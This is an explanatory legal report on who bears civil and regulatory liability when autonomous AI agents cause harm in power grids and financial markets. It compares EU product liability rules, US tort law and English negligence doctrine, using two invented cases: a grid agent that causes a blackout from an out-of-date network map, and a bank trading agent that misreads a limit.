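# Liability and Regulatory Accountability for Autonomous AI Actions in Critical Infrastructure

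## Who can be made to answer when an AI agent runs part of a grid or a market

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or placing orders, without a person approving each step. Critical infrastructure means services whose failure harms many people at once, such as electricity, water, payments and markets, though each law has its own list. When an agent does harm while running part of such a service, courts use product liability and negligence law to decide who compensates the victims, companies shift the cost among themselves by contract, and public authorities enforce separate rules on AI, cybersecurity, energy and finance. These rules differ between the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, but in all three a company or a person has to answer for the harm, because the agent is not a legal person and owns nothing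 with which to pay a judgment.

### Acting and advising

Power grids and financial markets have long used automatic equipment. Protective relays cut off faulty lines without human approval, and trading algorithms place orders faster than anyone could read them. But engineers mostly fix the rules for such equipment in advance. An agent that runs on a large language model (software that is trained on huge amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language) works out its own steps. It reads an instruction and whatever data it can reach, picks a tool, checks the result and picks the next tool, in a sequence its builders may never have considered.

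A company chooses how much an agent may do alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, separates autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts independently of its user, from capability, which is how well it performs on tests, and says that most agents are not fully autonomous. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses a similar distinction to build a five-level scale of how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume. At the middle level, agents carry out multi-step tasks while people supervise them and can interrupt and reverse their actions. At the top level, the organisation hands operational authority to the agents. The paper expects most real applications to stay at the middle level or below.

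Reversibility matters a good deal on that scale. The paper observes that an owner can undo the changes a coding agent saves to a software repository, but not the control commands an agent sends to an industrial chemical process. A power line is harder to classify, because the control room may be able to close a switch again within seconds but cannot undo what happened to people while the power was off.

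For questions of responsibility, the simplest way to sort uses of AI agents is by what a person still does. In advisory use, the software recommends an action and a person throws the switch or sends the order. In supervised use, the agent throws the switch while a person watches, can stop it, and may have to approve a few dangerous steps. In unsupervised use, people read the logs afterwards. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) says that in this last arrangement the user can monitor the agent and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise take part. At the next lower level of autonomy, the agent asks for approval when it fails or reaches a high-risk state, and the paper leaves open how to keep users from approving without looking. If they do, the organisation chart may show supervision that hardly happens in the control room.

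When a person acts on software's advice and harm follows, a court can ask why that person followed the advice. If an agent acts without such a person, the court instead asks who let it act, within what limits, and after what tests.

### The parties

Seven parties can appear in a dispute over an agent's actions. In rough order from the making of the model to the aftermath of the harm, they are:

- The developer, the company that trains the underlying AI model. It often knows nothing about the particular grid or trading desk.
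- The integrator, which builds a working agent on a developer's model and sells or installs it. It typically connects the agent to tools and data.
- The operator, the infrastructure company that runs the agent, such as an electricity distributor or a bank. The EU's AI Act calls it the "deployer".
- The human supervisor, usually an employee of the operator, who watches the agent and can stop it.
- The insurer, which has agreed to pay some of these parties' losses and may then try to recover the money from others.
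- The victim, who may be a customer of the operator or a stranger to all of them.
- The regulator, the public authority that oversees the operator, the AI system or both.

One company can hold several of these roles. A utility that develops an agent in-house, for example, is its own integrator. S&P Global (2026) asked staff at utilities and at oil and gas companies where their AI had come from over the previous year. Of those surveyed, 49% named internal development, 46% a custom third-party system, 46% an upgrade or add-on to existing software, and 45% hardware with embedded AI. A utility may hardly notice that it has acquired an agent if the agent arrives in a software update.

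When an autonomous system produces an unintended outcome, 36% of the companies in the same survey say responsibility lies with the internal technical team that builds or deploys it. Another 26% primarily blame the vendor, and 24% spread accountability across technical and business teams. These are internal arrangements, and neither a victim's claim nor a regulator's depends on them.

### Civil liability and regulatory accountability

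Civil liability is a duty to compensate someone for harm. The victim, or an insurer that has already paid the victim, starts a claim by suing. Unless the parties settle, a court decides the claim, and a defendant who loses pays damages to the claimant.

Regulatory accountability means answering to a public authority, even if no one was harmed. A case can start with a report the company must file, an inspection, or a breach of the rules. The authority decides the case, usually subject to appeal in court. It may order changes, impose a fine, ban a product or withdraw a licence, and in some sectors a manager can lose the right to hold a post. Fines generally go to the state, so a severe fine on an electricity distributor can leave a household with a ruined freezer no better off. A regulatory case and a liability claim can proceed at the same time on the same facts.

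Civil claims depend mainly on four legal concepts. To establish negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Under strict liability, a defendant can owe damages even after taking every reasonable precaution. Causation is the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for that conduct, and may then ask whether a later event broke the chain of causation. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. If a blackout costs a baker a day's sales but damages nothing, the loss is purely economic, and courts in many countries are much less willing to award compensation for it than for property damage such as a wrecked oven.

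In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Its central conclusion, according to Freshfields' summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), is that existing law can generally handle harm from AI without a new liability regime. The reasoning is that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it. Liability then depends largely on how autonomous the system was and how much supervision someone exercised or should have exercised.

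The statement does not bind any court, but it may still carry weight. Whittaker, who sat in the expert group behind it, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Rossini (2026) is less confident that existing law is enough, and finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability for AI agents remain, above all for the developers of the models.

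### How far agents act in late 2026

In electricity, much of what vendors call an agent only gives advice. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a report on a 2026 industry panel, provides one of the most detailed accounts. The California ISO, which oversees grid reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 700 new requests a day to take power plants or lines out of service. Each night, its agents go through over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flag anomalies. They also answer questions about procedures and raise alerts as conditions change. Staff keep final authority. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which sells the system, so the report's praise should be discounted somewhat. But a vendor has little reason to understate what its product does, and even the components OATI labels "autonomous agents" only analyse, monitor and advise.

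Other examples are similar. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an agent that runs a distribution control room's analysis tools and briefs the staff on the results. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents the technology as a source of real-time recommendations for the operators of the Texas grid.

Supervised action in the control room is still mostly a plan. At the panel that Khuhro describes, the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, set out a future control room in which AI would also help dispatch power plants, switch lines and restore power after a failure, with a human in the loop and manual control preserved. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support control-room staff in real time. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve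 service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, reports that some 70 executives and engineers from American and European utilities, technology companies and grid operators met in late 2025 and agreed that the near-term opportunity lies in helping engineers and control-room staff, not replacing them. *AI In Grid Operations*, from the analyst firm Verdantix, finds that adoption of AI for real-time autonomous control remains limited because of security, regulatory and operational risks.

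S&P Global's survey is good evidence that energy companies want AI agents to act, but weak evidence that agents already control the flow of power. In the survey, 27% of energy and utility respondents said that agentic AI was already fully integrated across their organisation, against 18% in all industries, and a further 33% said that particular departments or projects had adopted it. Companies intended about a quarter of the AI projects they had funded in the past year to become fully autonomous, acting without human intervention, and another 25% to act alone under predefined conditions. These autonomy figures are targets, and companies had terminated 34% of the projects they started in that year. The sample includes oil and gas companies, and the most popular general uses were summarising documents, managing data and drawing charts. The survey may count an agent as fully autonomous whether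 it updates a maintenance record without approval or opens a circuit breaker.

Reported adoption of AI agents is further along in finance. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, but here too the figure does not show what the agents were free to do. They seem most likely to work in the back office, since Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) finds that four of the industry's top five uses of AI are back-office functions, with process automation the most common at 79%.

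techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) documents live use of generative and agentic AI in capital markets and payments, and lists human oversight at scale among the problems firms are still working on. HM Treasury's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* calls payments by agents an emerging use.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports an older survey, by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, that did measure unsupervised decision-making. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, the survey found that one AI use in 50 involved fully autonomous decision-making and that most models served functions of low importance. The survey counted uses, whereas the Cloud Security Alliance counted firms, so the two results do not contradict each other. The 2024 figure is a baseline from before agents spread, and the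 two authorities are now working on a new survey.

After an AI agent acts, someone will have to establish what it did. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgment, not a survey result, but the article also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York's regulator has ordered utilities to list all their uses of AI.

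If the expert is right, the gap affects both kinds of accountability. A claimant who must prove that the harm would not have happened without someone's carelessness needs to know what the agent read, and Freshfields notes that opaque systems can make this causal link hard to prove. A regulator that demands an incident report needs the same record. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that under EU law the organisation that must explain an automated decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Piernot's examples are hiring, credit and customer complaints, but an operator that runs an integrator's agent on a developer's model could easily be in the same position.

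### Two invented cases

The following two cases are invented. They have no fixed country, so that the same facts can meet EU, British and American rules.

In the blackout case, an electricity distributor, the company that runs the local wires, uses an agent that an integrator built on a developer's model. The agent switches lines using an out-of-date network map, and 40,000 customers lose power for nine hours. A patient on a home ventilator dies. The power cut ruins €300,000 of household property. The distributor's own transformers suffer €2 million of damage, and factories lose €6 million of output, although their machines are unharmed.

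An out-of-date map is a realistic cause. At the panel that Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, warned that stale data leads agents to invalid answers and could lead to cascading failures. An out-of-date map also leaves it unclear who was at fault. The distributor may have failed to update the map, the integrator may have built an agent that never checks the map's date, and the developer's model may have failed to detect signs that the map was wrong. Apart from the death, the losses total €8.3 million, nearly three quarters of which is the factories' lost output, a pure economic loss.

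In the trading case, a bank's agent misreads a limit and sends unintended orders to the market for 20 minutes. The bank loses €90 million, and other investors gain or lose money by trading at distorted prices. Nobody is hurt and nothing breaks, so every loss is financial, and an investor who wants compensation has to show what the price would have been without the agent's orders. The bank can try to recover its €90 million only if someone else supplied the agent or the model. The bank's regulator can investigate even if no investor complains.

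## How product liability reaches the makers of an agent

People harmed in the hypothetical blackout can sue the electricity distributor for negligence, but some may also have a claim against the agent's makers. Under product liability, a claimant has to prove that a product was unsafe and that this caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. The EU's rules come from *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

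### Software and its manufacturers

The 1985 directive applied to movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether it covered software sold on its own. Article 4 of the new directive lists software as a product, and the preamble gives AI systems as an example. Software counts whether it is installed on the customer's machine or provided as a cloud subscription, but information and bare source code do not. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

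An agent that switches power lines is therefore a product, and the integrator that builds it is its manufacturer. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's agent is a manufacturer too. The developer of the underlying model probably counts as the maker of a component, since components can include intangible items and connected digital services. The directive treats software as a product however the supplier delivers it, so a developer's argument that it only sells access to a service looks weak. A developer might still make that argument because the directive does not mention AI models separately from AI systems.

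A component maker is liable only if its component was defective and made the whole product defective. The victim can then claim the full sum from either the component maker or the product's manufacturer. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are liable alongside it.

An electricity distributor that buys and runs an agent is normally just a user, and the directive does not make users liable. But a company that develops a product for its own use is a manufacturer. In-house development was the most common source of AI in S&P Global's survey of energy companies, so this rule could apply to many utilities.

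A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. Product safety law may say which modifications are substantial. If it sets no threshold, the modification must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also change the hazard or increase the risk. An electricity distributor that bought an agent to draft switching plans and then let it operate the switches would probably meet both conditions. It could still avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part of the agent it had not modified.

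### What makes an agent defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect. A warning in the manual cannot make an unsafe product safe, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration by the user. An integrator whose agent depends on a supervisor reading every alert overnight will therefore probably have difficulty defending it as safe.

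Courts must weigh all the circumstances, and several of those listed in Article 7 fit AI agents well. One is the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, so it is no defence that nobody programmed the agent to open a particular switch. Courts also consider the likely effect of other products on the agent and whether it meets safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. If an intruder takes over an agent through a weakness that made it less safe than the public may expect, the intruder's part in the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. A better product or a later update does not by itself prove a defect.

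Product liability for the out-of-date map in the blackout case depends partly on who supplied the map. A map file is information, so it is not a product. But the preamble treats the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a related service, and a related service within the manufacturer's control is a component. If the integrator supplies the network map as a live feed, a stale map may therefore be a defective component. If the distributor maintains its own map, the claimant has to argue that an agent which switches lines without checking the map's date is unsafe in itself. That argument seems strong, because it is foreseeable that the agent will be used with outdated records.

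### Evidence and presumptions

A ventilator patient's family cannot inspect a language model to find the fault. They must still prove damage, defect and causation, but the directive eases that burden in stages.

Once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees a document, and can require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. The defendant may also have to compile new documents.

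If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the claimant shows either that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. The safety rules may include the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. The family could argue that an agent that cuts off 40,000 customers has plainly malfunctioned, while the integrator would answer that the agent followed the map. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind.

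In complex cases, Article 10(4) also requires the court to presume defect or causation if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it despite the disclosure. The preamble lists machine learning as an example of complexity, and claimants need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions. The threshold for "excessive" difficulty may vary by country. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, finds less demanding wording in the Finnish and Swedish proposals and questions whether the directive permits it.

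The directive requires the defendant to disclose evidence but leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. This gap matters for infrastructure because, when the family sues the integrator, the best record of what the agent read and did may be on the electricity distributor's servers. If most utilities cannot reconstruct an agent's actions, as the expert quoted by Wilden believes, that record may not exist. A court could still apply the Article 10(4) presumption if the family had enough other evidence to show that a defect was likely.

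### The defences

Manufacturers usually argue in their defence that the product was probably sound when it left the factory and went wrong later. This defence makes sense for a kettle, which the maker cannot control after the sale. Software makers often keep control, so Article 11(2) removes the defence where the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, such as software and its updates, a related service or a substantial modification. Being able to supply updates is enough to count as control.

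The same exception covers missing updates that were necessary for safety. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that could have fixed a dangerous weakness and did nothing cannot defend itself by arguing that the product was safe when sold. The exception does not apply if the integrator sends a fix and the distributor does not install it, because the installation is beyond the integrator's control. Grid companies have good reasons to test updates before installing them on live equipment, so disputes about who delayed, and for how long, seem likely.

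Another defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. Courts judge this by the most advanced accessible knowledge, not by what the company itself knew. The defence looks weak for the blackout, because Alex Anderson's warning about stale data at the 2026 industry panel describes almost exactly what happened. It might work better for a kind of failure that no researcher had seen. Countries may remove the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products.

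The developer can also defend itself on the ground that a component maker is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to the instructions of the company that built it. The developer would argue that its general-purpose model was adequate and that the integrator should have added a check on the map's date. If the court agrees, only the integrator has to pay.

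Neither company can limit its liability to the victim by contract, and national law may not cap it. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who could be held liable. The right to sue generally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification to the product restarts this expiry period.

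### Whose losses count

Only natural persons have a right to compensation under the directive, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. It also covers income lost because of an injury. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

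The directive excludes property only if its owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, so it covers a car used for both family trips and client visits. But it excludes data if anyone uses them for professional purposes at all. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves.

Companies cannot claim under the directive because its purpose is to protect individuals, who seldom have a contract with the manufacturer or the means to investigate its product. A factory can negotiate terms with its suppliers and insure against interruption. The directive also excludes pure economic loss, whoever suffers it. The preamble contains no long explanation of this exclusion, but the usual reason in European law is that one mistake can cost an unlimited number of people money, and strict liability to all of them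 could be ruinous. Neither exclusion bars a claim under contract or negligence law.

Product liability therefore offers almost no remedy in the trading case, where every loss is financial. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise concludes that companies selling agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

### A surge and an interruption

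Electricity is itself a product, which gives some blackout victims a second possible claim. *Netzbetreiber haftet für Überspannungsschäden an Elektrogeräten nach Störungen bei der Stromversorgung* (2014) reports a case in which excess voltage after a power cut in a residential district destroyed a householder's appliances and damaged his heating. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held the network operator strictly liable in 2014. It reasoned that the operator had manufactured the electricity by transforming it to household voltage, that users need not expect such surges, and that the electricity reached the market only when it arrived at the customer's connection.

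The Court of Justice of the European Union took the same view of who the manufacturer is in *Cafpi SA and Aviva assurances SA v Enedis SA* (2022). It held that a distribution operator that changes the voltage for final customers is a producer of electricity, according to Agence Europe's *Product liability, Court of Justice of EU clarifies notion of ‘producer’*. National courts have disagreed, however, on whether a surge is a defect. In a 1997 Austrian case described in BIICL's *Austrian Supreme Court, Decision from 16.4.1997, 7Ob2414/96t*, a broken wire raised the voltage from 220 to 380 volts and ruined a couple's appliances. The court found no defect, because the network met the technical standards of the time and users could not expect more. The German approach seems closer to the new directive, under which liability depends on the product's safety rather than its supplier's diligence.

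In an interruption, no electricity arrives, so it is hard to argue that the customer received a defective product. The 2014 ruling does not decide this point, but its reasoning depends on electricity having been delivered. German law has a separate rule for interruptions, set out in Stromnetz Berlin's *§ 18 NAV Haftung bei Störungen der Anschlussnutzung*. The rule requires fault, but the operator has to disprove it. Ordinary carelessness does not make the operator liable for purely financial loss.

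Freezer contents that thaw in a power cut can count as damaged property. In LG Memmingen's *Schadensersatz wegen Stromausfall* (2021), a German regional court applied an older principle that whoever cuts off the supply a thing needs to survive has destroyed it, and awarded a business €12,741.81. A business whose machines merely stand idle has a weaker claim. The German cases listed in the University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law* include a 1977 ruling that refused compensation for business lost after someone damaged an electricity cable. Both decisions concern general tort law, but the distinction between ruined goods and lost trade also applies to a claim against the maker of an agent.

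### The blackout, loss by loss

If the agent was defective and the distributor bought it from the integrator, the directive's rules produce the following result.

| Loss | Claim against the agent's makers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the ventilator patient | Yes | The directive covers death; national law decides which relatives can claim and how much |
| €300,000 of household property | Yes, unless used only for work | Private and mixed-use property counts, with no minimum |
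| €2 million of damage to transformers | No | The owner is a company that uses them only professionally |
| €6 million of lost factory output | No | The claimants are companies, and the loss is purely economic |

The directive thus covers less than 4% of the €8.3 million, plus the damages for the death. The household claims total €300,000, or €7.50 for each of the 40,000 customers, and hardly anyone will sue for that alone. Consumer organisations may be able to bring a joint action where national law allows it. The integrator would worry mainly about the claim for the death.

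The integrator's best argument in that case is probably that the distributor should have updated the map. That may help when the companies later divide the loss, but it does not reduce what the integrator owes the family, because Article 13 keeps liability intact when a third party's omission contributed to the harm. A failed backup battery in the ventilator would not reduce it either, though it might give the family another manufacturer to sue. Only the fault of the patient, or of someone for whom the patient was responsible, could reduce the amount.

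The distributor itself would come under strict liability if it had built the agent in-house, because it would then be the agent's manufacturer. It could also owe compensation for burnt-out boilers, as a manufacturer of defective electricity, if the agent's switching had sent excess voltage into homes or if a surge had followed when the power came back. Compensation for the household's thawed food would still depend on the agent having been defective or a company having been careless.

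### Which agents and which countries

Article 2, as corrected, covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026; the original text said "after" that date. The 1985 rules still govern agents already on the market before then. A later update may change that, because the preamble treats a product as newly made available when an update or continued learning substantially modifies it. The new rules could therefore apply to an integrator that replaces the model inside an old agent and gives the agent new powers.

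Many member states are late. Around August 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished their legislation (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts and seven that had taken first steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament later passed its law in the week of 8 October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), the date scheduled for the vote (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

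This delay can hurt victims, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. A family in a country that missed the deadline for adopting it would have to rely on the old national law. Courts there must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the family might have a claim against the state for the delay.

CMS's *Transposition Time* points out that Northern Ireland also has to implement the directive. Great Britain keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the 1985 directive and defines a product as "any goods or electricity". Whether software alone fits that definition is still uncertain.

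### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on negligence rather than a defective product. It would not have introduced strict liability. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could have presumed a breach of duty if they refused. If a claimant showed that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care and that the AI system's output had caused the damage, the court could also have presumed that the breach influenced the output, as long as this was reasonably likely.

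Both businesses and individuals could have used these rules. In the blackout case, the rules might have helped the factories prove that the distributor's failure to update its map led the agent to open the wrong switch. But the proposal left the question of which losses deserve compensation to national law, so the factories would still have received nothing in a country that refuses claims for pure economic loss.

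The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a wider drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. The dispute returned to the European Parliament in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called the withdrawal a big mistake, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, another Socialist member, talks to Jahangir (2026) about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of AI suppliers. Kokalari's argument does not answer the objection to the withdrawal, because the AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI but gives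 an injured person no right to damages.

### American law

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and no single rule decides whether software is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, defines a product as tangible personal property. It also counts other things, such as electricity, as products when they are distributed and used in a similar way.

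In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm that estimated the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case brought after a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida made an early ruling that product claims could proceed over a chatbot app's design, but not over the ideas in its conversations. The parties later settled. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products.

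A grid agent should be more likely than a chatbot to count as a product, because the complaint is about a switch it opened rather than about words. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a US federal appeals court treated even an aviation chart as a product. It upheld strict liability against the chart's publisher after a plane crash, although the faulty landing procedure on the chart came from the government. Under the EU directive, the chart would probably count as information.

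If the agent is a product, the claimant usually alleges a design defect. Under the *Restatement*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. Some states use a test based on consumer expectations, either instead of this one or alongside it. California courts can require the manufacturer to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks.

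The alternative-design test suits a machine with a missing guard better than a trained model, where nobody can point to the faulty part. An expert could propose different training data or further training, but would have to show that the changed model would have left the switch closed, at a reasonable cost and without creating new dangers elsewhere. Showing this may require training a second model, and even then the answer can vary from one run to the next. Federal courts also do not admit a newer version that avoids the mistake as proof of a defect if the developer introduced it after the accident.

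A change to the software around the model is much easier to propose. A few lines of code could block every switching command when the map is more than a day old, and an expert can test them against the record of the accident. The American test may therefore lead claimants to sue the integrator, much as the component maker's defence does in Europe.

American law differs in that companies can use product liability for damage to property other than the product itself. The distributor might therefore recover the €2 million for its transformers from the integrator, unless their contract says otherwise. The factories would probably still recover nothing for their €6 million, because most states bar product claims for purely economic loss.

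## How negligence works when no person chose the harmful act

A victim without a contract usually has to sue for negligence when product liability does not apply, as when an electricity distributor merely runs an AI agent. The victim must show duty, carelessness and causation, and also that the harm was foreseeable.

Negligence law compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done. When the agent in the blackout case opens the wrong switch, no person chose that act, so the court has to look at what people decided before the agent acted.

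### The earlier human decision

Courts took this approach long before language models existed. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) cites *Pompeii Estates v. Consolidated Edison*, a 1977 case in which a New York court found a utility negligent after it cut off a house's electricity on a computer's instruction and the pipes froze. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) was a Singapore contract dispute over software that had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court asked what the programmer had known when writing the software.

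That question suits a program with fixed rules, but the developer of a trained model may not know how the model will respond to a given input. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 legal statement suggests courts will focus instead on the data a system learned from and on tests of its output.

In the blackout case, a claimant could point to several earlier decisions.

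| Decision | Possible carelessness | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the agent | No evidence that it worked on a network like this one | Distributor |
| Testing it | No trial with an out-of-date map | Integrator, distributor |
| Granting permissions | Power to cut off thousands of homes without approval | Distributor |
| Supervising it | More alerts than one person can read | Distributor |
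| Leaving it running | No reaction to earlier odd switching | Supervisor, distributor |

Permissions may be the easiest of these to attack in court, because someone has to set them and the settings usually leave a record.

### Who owes a duty of care

Herbosch writes that under American law, people generally owe reasonable care to anyone they put at risk of physical harm, and that using an AI agent does not raise the standard. The distributor's duty to the ventilator patient would therefore come from its control over the power supply, whether it used an agent or a person to switch the lines.

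American courts have sometimes limited this duty for utilities. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court rejected a claim against Con Edison by a tenant who had fallen on dark stairs during the 1977 blackout. The landlord, not the tenant, bought the electricity for the stairs, and the court feared liability to an unlimited number of people.

A duty of care is harder to establish further up the supply chain. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the taskforce's example of a company that builds a tool for reading medical scans. The company may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. The integrator in the blackout case is in a similar position if its agent gives the supervisor no sign that the map is old.

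The taskforce also considers an application developer more likely to have assumed a duty if it has issued updates to address risks. A&O Shearman finds this surprising, since it seems to punish developers for taking a precaution, but doubts that companies will stop updating. Withholding a fix makes harm more likely and could itself be careless.

The developer of a general-purpose model is more likely to avoid a duty of care. The taskforce thinks such a developer is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of its model. That argument would be much weaker if the developer had advertised the model for grid control.

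### What counts as reasonable care

Herbosch identifies two main duties of software developers: to build reliable software and to give users adequate instructions. Reliability is hard to reduce to one number because software can fail in different ways. A switching agent can open a switch that should stay closed, or leave one closed when a fallen line is still live, which may kill someone. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Further training also eventually costs more than the improvement is worth, and American courts sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm.

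Showing that an agent makes fewer mistakes than people is not a complete defence. Herbosch gives the example of a doctor who relies on an agent that outperforms human doctors but is outdated and worse than other available agents. The taskforce goes further and says that professionals may sometimes be negligent for not using AI at all, if a competent colleague would have used it. As agents improve, a distributor could conceivably be criticised for keeping a slow manual process as well as for automating it.

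Judges rarely know how to run a control room, so they rely on expert witnesses and published guidance. Mandagere reports that the taskforce calls industry guidance a "useful yardstick" of care. One possible yardstick for AI in industrial control is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other national agencies published in December 2025. It advises operators to keep people in the loop and plan for the AI to fail safely. IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, could also serve as a yardstick.

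Claimants usually introduce guidance documents through an expert, who shows that the guidance recommended a precaution, that similar companies knew about the precaution, and that the defendant did not take it. The court may then infer carelessness, even though the guidance was voluntary. A defendant that followed the guidance can likewise use it as evidence of care. In many American states, breaking a mandatory safety rule can by itself establish carelessness.

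A defendant can follow common practice and still be found negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugs carried them. The judges reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. This could matter for grid agents, because a distributor may be among the first to use one and have little established practice to cite.

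### Proving the cause

Whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness can depend on which careless act the claimant alleges. Suppose the ventilator patient's family alleges that the distributor was careless to let the agent switch lines without human approval. The distributor can reply that a supervisor looking at the same out-of-date map would have approved the switching. The family has a stronger case if it alleges that the distributor was careless in failing to update the map.

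A model's response can vary from run to run, so nobody can be certain what it would have done with a current map, but English civil courts require only a probability above one half. A&O Shearman notes that experts can run simulations with different inputs or guardrails. If the agent left the switch closed in 90 of 100 runs with a current map, that would be good evidence of what it would have done.

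Simulations require a record of what the agent read. If the record is missing because of the defendant's breach of duty, an English court can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically, as the Court of Appeal did in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010). Mandagere gives the example of an application developer that should have made its system record certain inputs. This approach helps claimants less than the presumptions in the EU's product liability directive, because they must still persuade the court with the available evidence.

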